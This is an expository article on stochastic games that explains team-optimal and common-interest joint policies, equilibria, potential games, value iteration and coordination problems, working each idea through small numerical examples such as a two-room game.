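# Common-interest and general-sum stochastic games: team-optimal joint policies and the gap between local and global optima

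## Stochastic games, joint policies and equilibrium

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, who act repeatedly in a shared environment. At every step, each player chooses an action. Their combined actions determine what each player earns and how likely each possible next situation is. Machine-learning researchers often call this model a Markov game. Researchers have used it to study advertising and pricing, interactions between species in fisheries, and game-playing programs. It is also a common setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error at the same time.

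Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model for two players with exactly opposed interests and proved that such a game has an equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current situation. Fink later extended the result to any number of players with any rewards, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. The study of players who want the same thing developed separately, in economics. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed to begin the scientific study of organisations with a particularly simple kind. In a 1972 book that *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes, Marschak and Radner defined a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. The members may act on different information, but because they share one goal, the theory has no incentive problem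 to solve, as the economist Groves points out. The members still have to find the right actions together, and they can fail to do so even in a very small game.

### The model

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, builds a stochastic game from these parts:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states, and a rule for which state comes first;
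- for each player i, a finite set of actions (one action from each player makes up a joint action, a);
- for each player i, a reward function rᵢ(s, a), which gives what that player earns when the players take joint action a in state s;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much a later reward counts against an earlier one.

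At each step, all the players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each player then receives a reward, and the game moves to the next state. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and joint action.

Some papers use costs, which players minimise, and others use rewards, which players maximise. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) uses costs, and a change of sign turns its results into statements about rewards. It also allows each player its own discount factor. Unlike the choice of sign, this is a substantive difference, because two players with identical rewards can still disagree about a plan if one discounts the future more heavily.

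The two-room game is roughly the smallest stochastic game in which shared interests do not determine the outcome. Two players begin in room one, where each can stay or move. The table lists the consequences of their choices.

| Room one | Player 2 stays | Player 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays** | each gets 1; they remain in room one | each gets 0; they remain in room one |
| **Player 1 moves** | each gets 0; they remain in room one | each gets 0; they enter room two |

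Room two gives each player a reward of 3 at every step forever, regardless of their actions. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its face value, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives another interpretation, in which the players do not discount rewards but the game ends with probability 0.1 after every step. This is close to Shapley's original version, in which, according to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, play ends with probability 1.

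### Policies and what they are worth

A policy is a player's complete plan. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and assigns a probability to each action there; a deterministic one puts all the probability on a single action. A joint policy, π, is one policy for each player. Its value to player i from state s is the expected discounted sum of that player's rewards:

Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

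There is a shorter way to compute it. The value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Vᵢ(s′; π) ].

This lets us compute the values in the two-room game by hand. Room two gives a reward of 3 at each step and leads back to itself, so its value satisfies V = 3 + 0.9V, and V = 30. If both players always stay in room one, its value satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10 for each player. If both move together, they earn nothing for one step and then reach room two, so the value of moving is 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. If one player always moves and the other always stays, their actions never match and they earn 0.

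The policy "always move" is therefore worth 27 with one partner and 0 with another. The value of a joint policy describes the policies in combination, so reading it as one player's score can mislead. Garrido-Merchán works through a game between two opposed players in which a fixed pair of policies earns the row player 6.711 from the starting state. That player could guarantee itself only 4.737 against an opponent who replied as well as possible, so the higher figure is due to the opponent's weak policy.

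### One state, or one player

In a matrix game, each player picks an action once, and a table lists the rewards for every combination of actions. A stochastic game with a single state is a matrix game played repeatedly. A stochastic game with more states has one such table for each state. The game theorist Raghavan describes Shapley's model as one where the players play one of several matrix games, and their choices determine the probabilities of which one they play next.

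For a forward-looking player, though, each entry in the table must include the value of the next state as well as the immediate reward, and that value depends on what the players will do later. If both players in room one expect to stay forever after the present step, staying together now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, a mismatch is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and moving together is worth 27. If they instead expect to move together at the next opportunity, the same three entries become 25.3, 24.3 and 27, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

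With a single player, a stochastic game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent that plans over time. This is a much easier problem. The best achievable value, V\*, is the only solution of

V\*(s) = max over a of E[ r(s, a) + γ V\*(s′) ],

and a player who picks a maximising action in each state achieves it. Neither randomising nor remembering the past can do better.

A player with company can sometimes fall back on this easier problem. If every other player follows a fixed stationary policy, their behaviour is just another source of chance, and player i can average over it. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except i, and π₋ᵢ for their policies. The transitions that player i faces are then

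Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over a₋ᵢ,

and the same averaging gives player i's rewards. Garrido-Merchán sets this out as an exact result: the player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. It holds only while the others keep their policies fixed. When everyone learns at once, each player's problem changes under it as the others adapt, and the guarantees of single-agent learning methods lapse.

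### Best replies and equilibrium

A best reply is a policy that maximises one player's value from every state while the other players' policies stay fixed. The player then faces a Markov decision process, so a deterministic best reply always exists, and there may be several.

If a partner always stays in room one, a player who also stays earns 10. A player who moves for one step and then goes back to staying earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This check is enough to show that staying is the best reply, because in a Markov decision process, if no single-step change improves a policy, no other change does either (moving at every step, for example, earns 0). Against a partner who always moves, the best reply is to move, which is worth 27, whereas staying for one step first is worth 0.9 × 27 = 24.3.

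A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every player's policy is a best reply to the others. When the policies are stationary and the condition holds from every state, it is usually called a Markov perfect equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues describe a test for a proposed joint policy, which fixes every policy except player i's, solves the resulting single-player problem to check whether i could do better, and repeats this for each player. By this test, the two-room game has two equilibria in deterministic policies, moving together and staying together. Staying together has little more than a third of the value of moving together, but neither player can gain by deviating alone. The mismatched policies fail the test because either player would gain by copying the other.

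Every stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one Markov perfect equilibrium, as Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964. The equilibrium may require random policies, because some games have no deterministic equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If both players choose a face with certainty, the loser would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium has each player choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

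A player who knows that an equilibrium exists still knows little about its payoff. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Meeting at the opera gives the opera fan 2 and the football fan 1, and meeting at the football reverses these payoffs. Both outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise, fail to meet five times in nine, and receive two-thirds each on average. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a report of convergence to a Nash equilibrium is not a claim about performance.

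Identical rewards do not prevent this. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a one-state example, restated here with rewards instead of costs. Two players each choose action 1 or action 2. If both choose 1, each gets −a; if both choose 2, each gets a; if they differ, each gets −a − 1, where a is any positive number. Both matching choices are equilibria, and the difference in value between them is 2a/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as a does. The gap can also grow without limit in the two-room game. If the reward in room two were 300 per step instead of 3, moving together would be worth 2,700, but staying would still be an equilibrium because a player who moves alone never reaches room two.

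### Two questions

A joint policy is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own policy. Pareto dominance can be used to compare any two joint policies, and one dominates the other if it is at least as good for every player and strictly better for at least one. Moving together Pareto-dominates staying because it gives both players 27 instead of 10.

The prisoner's dilemma, like the two-room game, has a poor equilibrium, but for a different reason. Two players each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting is each player's best reply whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium when they play once, even though mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates it. In the two-room game, the better joint policy is itself an equilibrium,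 so players who reached it would have no reason to leave, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player would abandon mutual cooperation to get 5.

When the dilemma is repeated, players who remember past moves can sustain cooperation. Garrido-Merchán calculates that, with these payoffs, a threat to defect forever after a single betrayal makes cooperation an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least one half. Stationary policies cannot carry out that threat because they depend only on the current state, which in a one-state game does not record the betrayal. A single player in a Markov decision process loses nothing by ignoring the past, but when there are several players, ignoring it can remove equilibria that all of them would prefer.

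Even with memory, the players in the prisoner's dilemma cannot both get 5, the payoff each would like best. The first of two questions to ask about any stochastic game is whether every player can have their best outcome at once. In the two-room game they can, because no joint policy is worth more than 27 to either player from room one, and moving together gives 27 to both. Such a joint policy is called team-optimal. Where none exists, whatever is best for one player leaves another with less than their best, and someone has to decide how to weigh the players' interests.

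Players may fail to reach an outcome that is best for all of them. In the two-room game, both players prefer room two, and a planner who chose both players' actions would move them there at the first step. But if each player adjusts only their own policy, and both start from a policy of staying, each has a good reason to stay, because moving towards room two alone lowers the return from 10 to 9.

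## Testing whether one joint policy is best for every player

A team is a game in which all players have the same reward function and the same discount factor. Yongacoglu and colleagues start from this definition and add two wider ones that apply to any stochastic game. Written with rewards, a deterministic joint policy π\* is team-optimal if

Vᵢ(s; π\*) = max over π of Vᵢ(s; π), for every player i and every state s.

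The maximum is over all deterministic joint policies, so a team-optimal policy must give each player as much as it could get by controlling everyone. A best reply only has to give a player the most it can get while the other players' policies stay fixed. Every team-optimal policy is therefore an equilibrium, but the converse does not always hold. Including randomised policies would not raise the maximum, because someone who controlled every player would face a Markov decision process, which always has an optimal deterministic policy.

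A common-interest game has at least one team-optimal policy, and every deterministic joint policy that is not team-optimal is strictly worse for every player. To compare two policies, Yongacoglu and colleagues add up each player's values over all starting states, because one policy is rarely strictly better than another from every state. In the two-room game, every joint policy is worth 30 from room two, so policies can differ in value only from room one. A team-optimal policy is at least as good as any other from each state, so a policy with a lower total must have a lower value from at least one state.

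Every team is a common-interest game, because some joint policy maximises the shared value and is therefore best for every player. Any joint policy that falls short of this maximum does so by the same amount for every player.

### Related terms

The phrase "common interests" comes from work on much simpler games, in which two players each choose once. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, defined such a game as having common interests if one pair of payoffs is strictly higher, for both players, than every other pair the game can produce. They distinguished this from common payoffs, where the two players receive equal amounts at every outcome. A game with common payoffs has common interests, but players with common interests can earn quite different amounts.

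With a single state, this condition and the one for stochastic games hold for the same two-player games. Both concern payoffs, so several pairs of actions may lead to the best pair of payoffs. Both are stricter than Pareto dominance because they require every player to gain.

Aumann and Sorin asked when self-interested play must lead to cooperation. In their theorem, two players repeat a game many times, and each gives a small probability to the other being an automaton that follows a fixed rule and remembers only the last few moves. If the players have common interests, equilibria without randomisation exist, and all of them give payoffs close to the best pair. If there are several efficient outcomes, such equilibria do not exist in general, because the players disagree about which outcome to reach. Aumann and Sorin write that under common interests "there is no issue of compromise", but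 repetition alone does not guarantee cooperation even when the payoffs are identical.

Machine-learning papers often call common-interest games "no-conflict" games. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a game as no-conflict if the same set of joint policies maximises every player's expected return. Any joint policy outside that set is then suboptimal for every player, so the two terms mean the same thing as long as both use the same measure of return. Yongacoglu and colleagues count the return from every state, whereas Christianos and colleagues measure it only from the start of the game and also study games in which players may see only part of the state.

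Christianos and colleagues count 21 distinct no-conflict games with two players and two actions each, which a short calculation confirms. Each player ranks the four outcomes without ties, and the outcome they both like best goes in the top-left cell. Each player can rank the other three outcomes in 6 ways, which gives 36 games. Swapping the two players leaves 6 of these games unchanged and groups the other 30 into 15 equivalent pairs, so there are 21 distinct games.

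"Team-optimal" has a second meaning that can cause confusion. In *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025), a team-optimal solution minimises a single cost function for the whole team, while the members may have different costs of their own. Such a solution can leave a member worse off than another solution would. If the team's goal in the prisoner's dilemma is to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, mutual cooperation is team-optimal in this second sense, with a total of 6. It is not team-optimal in the sense used here, because each player would prefer to be the only one to defect. Garrido-Merchán points out that giving each player the summed reward produces a different game with a different answer, and recommends reporting this as a change to the problem.

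### The overlap test

The definitions compare a policy with every other joint policy, and there may be an enormous number of them. But solving one planning problem per player and comparing the answers state by state is enough.

Imagine a planner who controls all the players but cares only about player i. This planner faces a Markov decision process whose actions are the joint actions. Its best achievable value, Vᵢ\*, satisfies

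Vᵢ\*(s) = max over a of Qᵢ\*(s, a), where Qᵢ\*(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γᵢ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ\*(s′), summed over s′.

Qᵢ\*(s, a) is what player i gets if everyone takes joint action a in state s and then does whatever is best for player i. Let Lᵢ(s) be the set of joint actions that maximize Qᵢ\*(s, a).

A deterministic joint policy gives player i the best possible value from every state exactly when it chooses a joint action from Lᵢ(s) in every state s. If it does, Vᵢ\* satisfies the equation for the policy's value, and since that equation has only one solution, the policy's value is Vᵢ\*. If it chooses a joint action outside Lᵢ(s) in some state s, its value there is below Vᵢ\*(s), even if play afterwards is optimal for player i.

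All the players see the state, so they can carry out any policy that assigns one joint action to each state, with each player doing its own part. Such a policy is best for everyone if each of its joint actions is on every player's list for that state. **A team-optimal policy therefore exists exactly when every state has at least one joint action that is on all the players' lists.** The choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the players can find all the team-optimal policies by picking any shared joint action in each state.

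The game is common-interest exactly when the players' lists are identical in every state. If they are, a policy that uses a joint action outside the lists in any state gives every player less than their best value, as the definition requires. Suppose instead that the lists overlap in every state, but in one state player 1's list has a joint action that player 2's does not. Switching a team-optimal policy to that joint action in that state makes it worse for player 2, so it is no longer team-optimal, but it is no worse for player 1, which violates the second condition.

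Some users care only about the state in which play begins. With positive discount factors, a joint policy then has to choose from the overlap only in the states that play can reach under that policy. The check goes as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the lists do not overlap.
2. In the other states, cross out any shared joint action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark any state that has no shared joint action left, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

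If the starting state is still unmarked, some joint policy is best for every player from that state. Common interest from that state requires the lists to coincide in every state that the players can reach by following them.

Whether a game has a team-optimal policy can depend on whether we test one starting state or all of them. Suppose the two-room game had a third room that no action leads to, where the players would face the battle of the sexes forever. Tested from every state, the enlarged game has no team-optimal policy, because the lists are disjoint in the third room. But play that starts in room one never reaches the third room, so moving together is still best for both players from there.

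Ties also complicate comparing the lists. If all players share a single best joint action in each state, small errors in the rewards or probabilities will not change the result. But if a player has two equally good joint actions, even a tiny error can remove one from that player's list. A tie between estimated values usually means that the data cannot settle the classification.

### Four versions of the two-room game

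In the two-room game, only room one needs testing, because actions in room two have no effect and every joint action there is on every list. If a player receives a reward of r per step in room two, moving there together immediately is worth γr/(1 − γ) to that player, and staying in room one together forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Moving is therefore better when γr > 1, which means r > 10/9 with a discount factor of 0.9. A mismatch is never on a list, because it wastes a step and leaves the players in the same room.

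In the next table, only the rewards that players 1 and 2 receive in room two change. Each entry is a value of Qᵢ\* in room one, so "stay" means staying together for one step and then doing what is best for that player.

| Room two pays | Player 1: stay, move | Player 2: stay, move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 25.3, 27 | 25.3, 27 | Team |
| (3, 2) | 25.3, 27 | 17.2, 18 | Common-interest, but not a team |
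| (3, 10/9) | 25.3, 27 | 10, 10 | Team-optimal policy exists, but no common interest |
| (5, 0.5) | 41.5, 45 | 10, 4.5 | No team-optimal policy |

When room two gives rewards of (3, 2), the players receive different amounts, but each player's list contains only "move together". Different discount factors can have the same effect. If room two gives both players 3 but player 2's discount factor is 0.5, the game is no longer a team game, although moving is still the only best choice for each player. If player 2's discount factor is 0.3, moving is worth about 1.29 to that player and staying about 1.43, so there is no team-optimal policy even though the players have identical rewards.

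The (3, 10/9) version shows why common interest requires the lists to coincide. Moving together is best for both players, so it is team-optimal. But player 2 also gets 10 from staying, which lowers player 1's return by 17, so player 2 cannot tell from its own return whether the pair has found the team-optimal policy. In a common-interest game each player can, at least in principle, because every deterministic joint policy that is not team-optimal gives it a lower return. Yongacoglu and colleagues base their learning method on this fact.

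In the (5, 0.5) version, the lists have no entries in common, so choosing a joint policy requires weighing one player's return against the other's. The players still have the same reward table in room one and nothing to decide in room two, so comparing only the immediate rewards for each action would show no disagreement. The conflict is over which room to be in, so the lists have to be based on long-run values.

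The classification does not predict where players will end up. Staying together and moving together are both equilibria in all four versions. Even when the rewards in room two are (5, 0.5), player 2 gets 4.5 by following a partner who always moves and nothing by refusing.

### Three standard games

In a game with one state, the actions do not affect what happens next, so each player's list contains only the joint actions with the highest immediate reward for that player.

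In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. With the payoffs that Christianos and colleagues use, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting the stag together is the only best outcome for each player, so the game is common-interest. It is not a team game, because the players get different payoffs when they choose differently.

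Neither the battle of the sexes nor the prisoner's dilemma has a team-optimal policy, because the players' lists of best outcomes don't overlap. In the battle of the sexes, the opera fan's list has only the outcome where both go to the opera, and the football fan's has only the outcome where both go to the football. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's list has only the outcome in which that player alone defects, so mutual cooperation is on neither list.

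An example from Garrido-Merchán is the same kind of case as the (3, 10/9) version. The first row has payoffs (2, 2) and (4, 4), and the second has (5, 4) and (1, 0). The row player's only best outcome is (5, 4), while the column player gets its maximum of 4 at both (5, 4) and (4, 4), so their sets of best outcomes overlap but are not identical.

### Why a potential function is not a common interest

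Some games have a potential function, a single quantity that tracks every player's gains and losses from changing its own behaviour. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define the version for stochastic games. A game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that, for every state s, every player i and all policies,

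Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

Whenever only one player changes policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's value. A team meets this condition, with the shared value as Φ. The property is useful for learning because players who each follow their own gradient are all performing gradient ascent on Φ.

Leonardos and colleagues describe the players in potential games as perfectly aligned. That is true only of the changes each player makes to its own policy. The definition is equivalent to splitting each player's value into two parts:

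Vᵢ(s; π) = Φ(s; π) + Uᵢ(s; π₋ᵢ).

Uᵢ depends only on what the others do. It can take any form, and it may contain most of what player i cares about.

The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game even though its players' interests conflict. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. A potential of 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one player defects and 3 for mutual defection matches these gains. The other part of a player's payoff, Uᵢ, is 3 if the partner cooperates and −2 if the partner defects. When a player switches to defecting, the partner's payoff falls by 3 if the partner cooperates and by 4 if the partner defects, but the potential rises in both cases.

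The same calculation works for the other two games. The values below are for one round. In the repeated game with stationary policies, every value is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

| Game | Potential of each outcome | Highest potential |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both cooperate 0; one defects 2; both defect 3 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | both hunt the stag 1; they differ 0; both hunt hares 2 | Both hunt hares |
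| Battle of the sexes | opera 2; football 2; each at their own favourite 1; each at the other's favourite 0 | Opera and football tie |

The Stag Hunt has both a common interest and a potential, but the team-optimal outcome pays each hunter 4, while the potential is highest where each gets 2. Maximizing a potential therefore doesn't guarantee finding the best joint policy, even when the players agree on which policy is best. In a team, maximizing the potential Φ does find the best joint policy if Φ is the shared value.

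A potential in each state's reward table does not guarantee one for the whole game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example of a two-state game with players A and B. Player A gets 2 in state 0 and player B gets 2 in state 1, whatever they do. If their actions match, they stay in the same state; if not, they switch. In state 0, player A wants to match and player B wants to differ, and in state 1 it is the other way round, so they are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state. Every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium, and this game has none, so it is not a Markov potential game. It also fails the overlap test, because the lists are disjoint in both states.

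A Markov potential game can also contain a purely competitive state. In another of their examples, one state has a constant-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The next state gives each player the reward the other has just earned, scaled up to cancel the discounting. Both players therefore receive the same total over the two steps, which makes the whole game a Markov potential game.

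A common interest does not guarantee a potential either. Take the (3, 2) version of the two-room game, start with both players staying, and change one policy at a time:

- Player 1 switches to moving and its value falls from 10 to 0, a change of −10.
- Player 2 switches to moving and its value rises from 0 to 18, a change of +18.
- Player 1 switches back to staying and its value falls from 27 to 0, a change of −27.
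- Player 2 switches back to staying and its value rises from 0 to 10, a change of +10.

The players are back where they began, so a potential would have to return to its original value. The changes add up to −9, so this common-interest game has no exact potential.

Garrido-Merchán gives two sufficient conditions for a Markov potential game. The first is a common reward, and the second is a shared reward plus a term that depends only on the state and the player's own action. The (3, 2) version is also a counterexample to the second condition. It meets that condition because room two gives both players a reward of 2, plus a bonus of 1 for player 1. But player 1's bonus also depends on how soon the pair reaches room two, which the partner's actions affect. The second condition is sufficient if actions don't affect which state comes next. Leonardos and colleagues include that restriction in one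 of their sufficient conditions, which covers games with a potential in every state.

There are looser kinds of potential. An ordinal potential only has to rise when the player who changes policy gains, and a weighted one may scale each player's gains by a different positive constant. Some common-interest games do not have even these. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a one-state example in costs, and subtracting each cost from 20 turns it into these rewards:

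| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 10, 17 | 15, 13 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 15, 13 | 10, 17 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |

Row 3, column 3 pays both players 20, and every other outcome is strictly worse for both. If they start at row 1, column 1, the row player gains by switching to row 2. The column player then gains by switching to column 2, the row player by returning to row 1, and the column player by returning to column 1. The game therefore has no potential, because a potential would have to rise at all four steps and still end where it began. Each switch is also a best reply, so players who make only these switches will circle among the four outcomes and never reach row 3, column 3. This means the game is not "weakly acyclic".

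## Computing a team-optimal policy when the game is known

If every member of a team sees the state, a planner can treat the team as a single decision-maker whose actions are the joint actions. The states, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor stay the same, and the result is an ordinary Markov decision process. Boutilier used this model in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), and researchers still call it a multi-agent Markov decision process.

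A planner who controls all the players has options that separate players lack. For example, it could toss one coin and send both players to room two on heads, while players who each toss their own coin would sometimes go to different rooms. As Garrido-Merchán notes, these options never raise the best achievable value, because the planner always has a deterministic optimal policy, which the players can carry out separately.

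### Value iteration on the two-room game

Value iteration is a standard way to solve a Markov decision process. It starts with a guess of zero for every state and improves the guess in repeated sweeps:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ], summed over s′.

In the two-room game, each sweep compares three cases in room one. Staying together gives 1 plus 0.9 times the current guess for room one, a mismatch gives 0.9 times that guess, and moving together gives 0.9 times the current guess for room two.

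| Sweep | Stay together | Mismatch | Move together | Value of room one | Value of room two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 2.43 | 5.13 | 5.13 | 8.13 |
| 10 | 14.84 | 13.84 | 16.54 | 16.54 | 19.54 |
| 50 | 25.15 | 24.15 | 26.85 | 26.85 | 29.85 |
| Limit | 25.3 | 24.3 | 27 | 27 | 30 |

The first sweep accounts for only one step, so staying is best. From the second sweep onwards, moving together is best, and the policy no longer changes. The values take longer to settle. After the first sweep, each room's value at sweep k is 30 × 0.9ᵏ below its final value, and this error drops below 0.01 at sweep 76.

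Policy iteration, another standard method, reaches a team-optimal policy in fewer steps. It computes the value of a joint policy, switches each state to the joint action that looks best under those values, and repeats. If it starts with both players always staying, the first round switches them to moving, because the planner changes both players' actions at once. The next round leaves the policy unchanged.

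The same methods work in a common-interest game, using the rewards and discount factor of any one player. All players have the same best joint actions in every state, so a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for all. When the rewards in room two are (3, 2), for example, planning with either player's rewards leads to moving together. A player can therefore plan without knowing the others' rewards, provided it knows the game is common-interest.

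If a team-optimal policy exists but the game is not common-interest, one player's rewards may not be enough to find it. When room two pays (3, 10/9), staying and moving tie for player 2, so a planner who used only that player's rewards might choose staying, which is worse for player 1. If the players have the same discount factor, the planner can instead maximise the sum of their rewards. No joint policy can give a total above V₁\* + V₂\*, and a policy reaches that total only if it gives each player its best value. Here the total is 37 for moving and 35.3 for staying once, so the planner chooses moving.

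Maximising the sum finds a team-optimal policy whenever one exists, but it also returns a policy when none exists. If the rewards in room two are (5, 0.5), moving maximises the sum but leaves player 2 with 4.5 instead of 10. Someone who has not already classified the game would still need the overlap test to know whether the policy is team-optimal.

### When several joint policies are optimal

Value iteration produces a list of best joint actions, and the players may still have to choose between them. Suppose room one has a red door and a blue door to room two, and each player must pick one at every step. They get 0 whatever they pick, but they enter room two only if they pick the same door and otherwise remain in room one. Going through either door together is worth 27, while picking different doors is worth 24.3, but only if the players agree at the next step.

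If the players plan separately, and player 1 settles on red while player 2 settles on blue, each has correctly computed half of an optimal joint policy. But the halves belong to different policies, so the players stay in room one forever and earn 0. For the same reason, policies from separate training runs can fail when paired.

Ties are harmless in room two, where the actions have no effect and so every joint action is optimal. They cause this problem when the players can combine parts of different optimal joint actions into a suboptimal one, as happens here with red and blue. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats the reduction to a single decision process as exact if a central controller issues the joint actions, but only as an analogy if the players act separately.

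The players can avoid the problem by agreeing on a convention. For example, they could number the players and actions, list the optimal joint actions in numerical order, and each carry out their part of the first one. Everyone who knows the game and the numbering will then choose the same joint action without communicating. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* discusses conventions imposed by a designer and conventions learned by the players, and it breaks the problem up so that players can coordinate one state at a time. Rounding errors can undo a convention by making different joint actions look slightly better to different players, so the players should treat near-ties as ties.

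A fixed ordering also works. Player 1 picks a door first, and player 2 sees the choice and follows. If the rules require simultaneous moves, player 1 can announce its choice beforehand, which takes one bit in this game. But communication is not always practical. Sokota (2020) notes in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that the equipment may be too expensive or create a security risk, and that messages may arrive late.

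Players with no convention, ordering or communication could pick doors at random until they match. The value V of this strategy satisfies V = 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 0.9V, so V is about 24.5, only about 2.5 less than with perfect coordination.

The loss would be greater if mismatches were penalized. Suppose each player receives a penalty of c when they pick different doors, and they can also stay in room one together for a reward of 1, as in the original game. Picking doors at random is then worth (13.5 − 0.5c)/0.55, which is less than the 10 they would get by staying forever once c exceeds 16. Ordinary value iteration still assigns room one a value of 27, whatever the penalty, because a central planner never picks mismatched doors.

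Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, extended value iteration to deal with this. The method adds the state of the coordination mechanism, such as whether the players have already agreed on a door, to the state of the game. The players can then account for the risk of a mismatch and avoid situations that require coordination if the risk is too high.

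### The cost of adding players

In a team game with one state, a planner can read through the payoff table once and keep the largest entry, which takes time proportional to the size of the table. With more states, the time is polynomial in the product of the number of states and the number of joint actions. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Garrido-Merchán calculates that with five actions each, two players have 25 joint actions, five have 3,125, ten have 9,765,625 and twenty have about 95 trillion.

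Planners can sometimes avoid writing out the whole table. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) also treats the team as one large Markov decision process, but represents it in factored form and approximates its value by a sum of simpler functions. If ten players with five actions each stand in a line, and each function depends on the actions of two neighbours, nine tables of 25 entries replace one table of nearly 10 million. To find the best joint action, the planner records player 1's best action for each action of player 2, adds the resulting values to the table for players 2 and 3, and continues along the line. The answer is exact only if the true value function splits up in this way, and the saving shrinks as more players interact directly.

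### When players see different things

Treating the team as one decision-maker assumes that every player has the same information. Garrido-Merchán uses a game with two rescuers to show what can go wrong when players have different information. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, and then chooses a door. Both get 10 if both choose the victim's door, −10 if both choose the other door, and a penalty if they choose different doors.

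A planner who saw both signals could send the rescuers through the same door every time and earn 6 on average. Without that planner, each rescuer has four possible rules: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left or always go right. If the penalty for splitting up is 20, following the signals earns −0.4 on average, because the rescuers disagree 32% of the time. The best of the 16 pairs of rules then sends both rescuers through the same fixed door and earns 0. If the penalty is only 2 and the signals are just as accurate, the best pair follows the signals and earns 5.36.

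Trying every pair of rules works for the rescuers but not for larger games. Chu and Halpern (2018), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, studied a very simple class of such problems. Chance picks one of finitely many situations, two players each observe something about it and make one move, and both receive the same payoff. Chu and Halpern proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some joint policy has an expected payoff of at least a given number. They measured the size of the problem by the number of nodes in the game tree, which lays out every possible sequence of moves. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no algorithm can always solve such a problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

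The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a game. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x or not-y or z". The game works as follows:

1. Chance picks a clause and one of its three terms, with every choice equally likely.
2. Player 1 sees only the variable in that term and declares it true or false.
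3. Player 2 sees only the clause and names one of its three terms.
4. Both players get 3 if player 2 names the term that chance picked and player 1's declaration makes it true. Otherwise they get 0.

Player 2 names the right term one time in three, so the expected payoff cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if player 1's declarations satisfy every clause. Computing the value of the best joint policy would therefore solve the puzzle.

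This hardness depends on chance making the first move and on the players seeing different things. The problem is easy if chance makes no move, if there is only one player, or if both players know exactly which situation they are in. It is also easy given a payoff table with a row for each of player 1's policies and a column for each of player 2's, but that table can be far larger than the game tree. Suppose each player has 20 possible observations and two actions, with one situation for each pair of observations. The game tree has 1,600 outcomes, but each player has 2²⁰ policies, or about a million, so the table has about a trillion entries.

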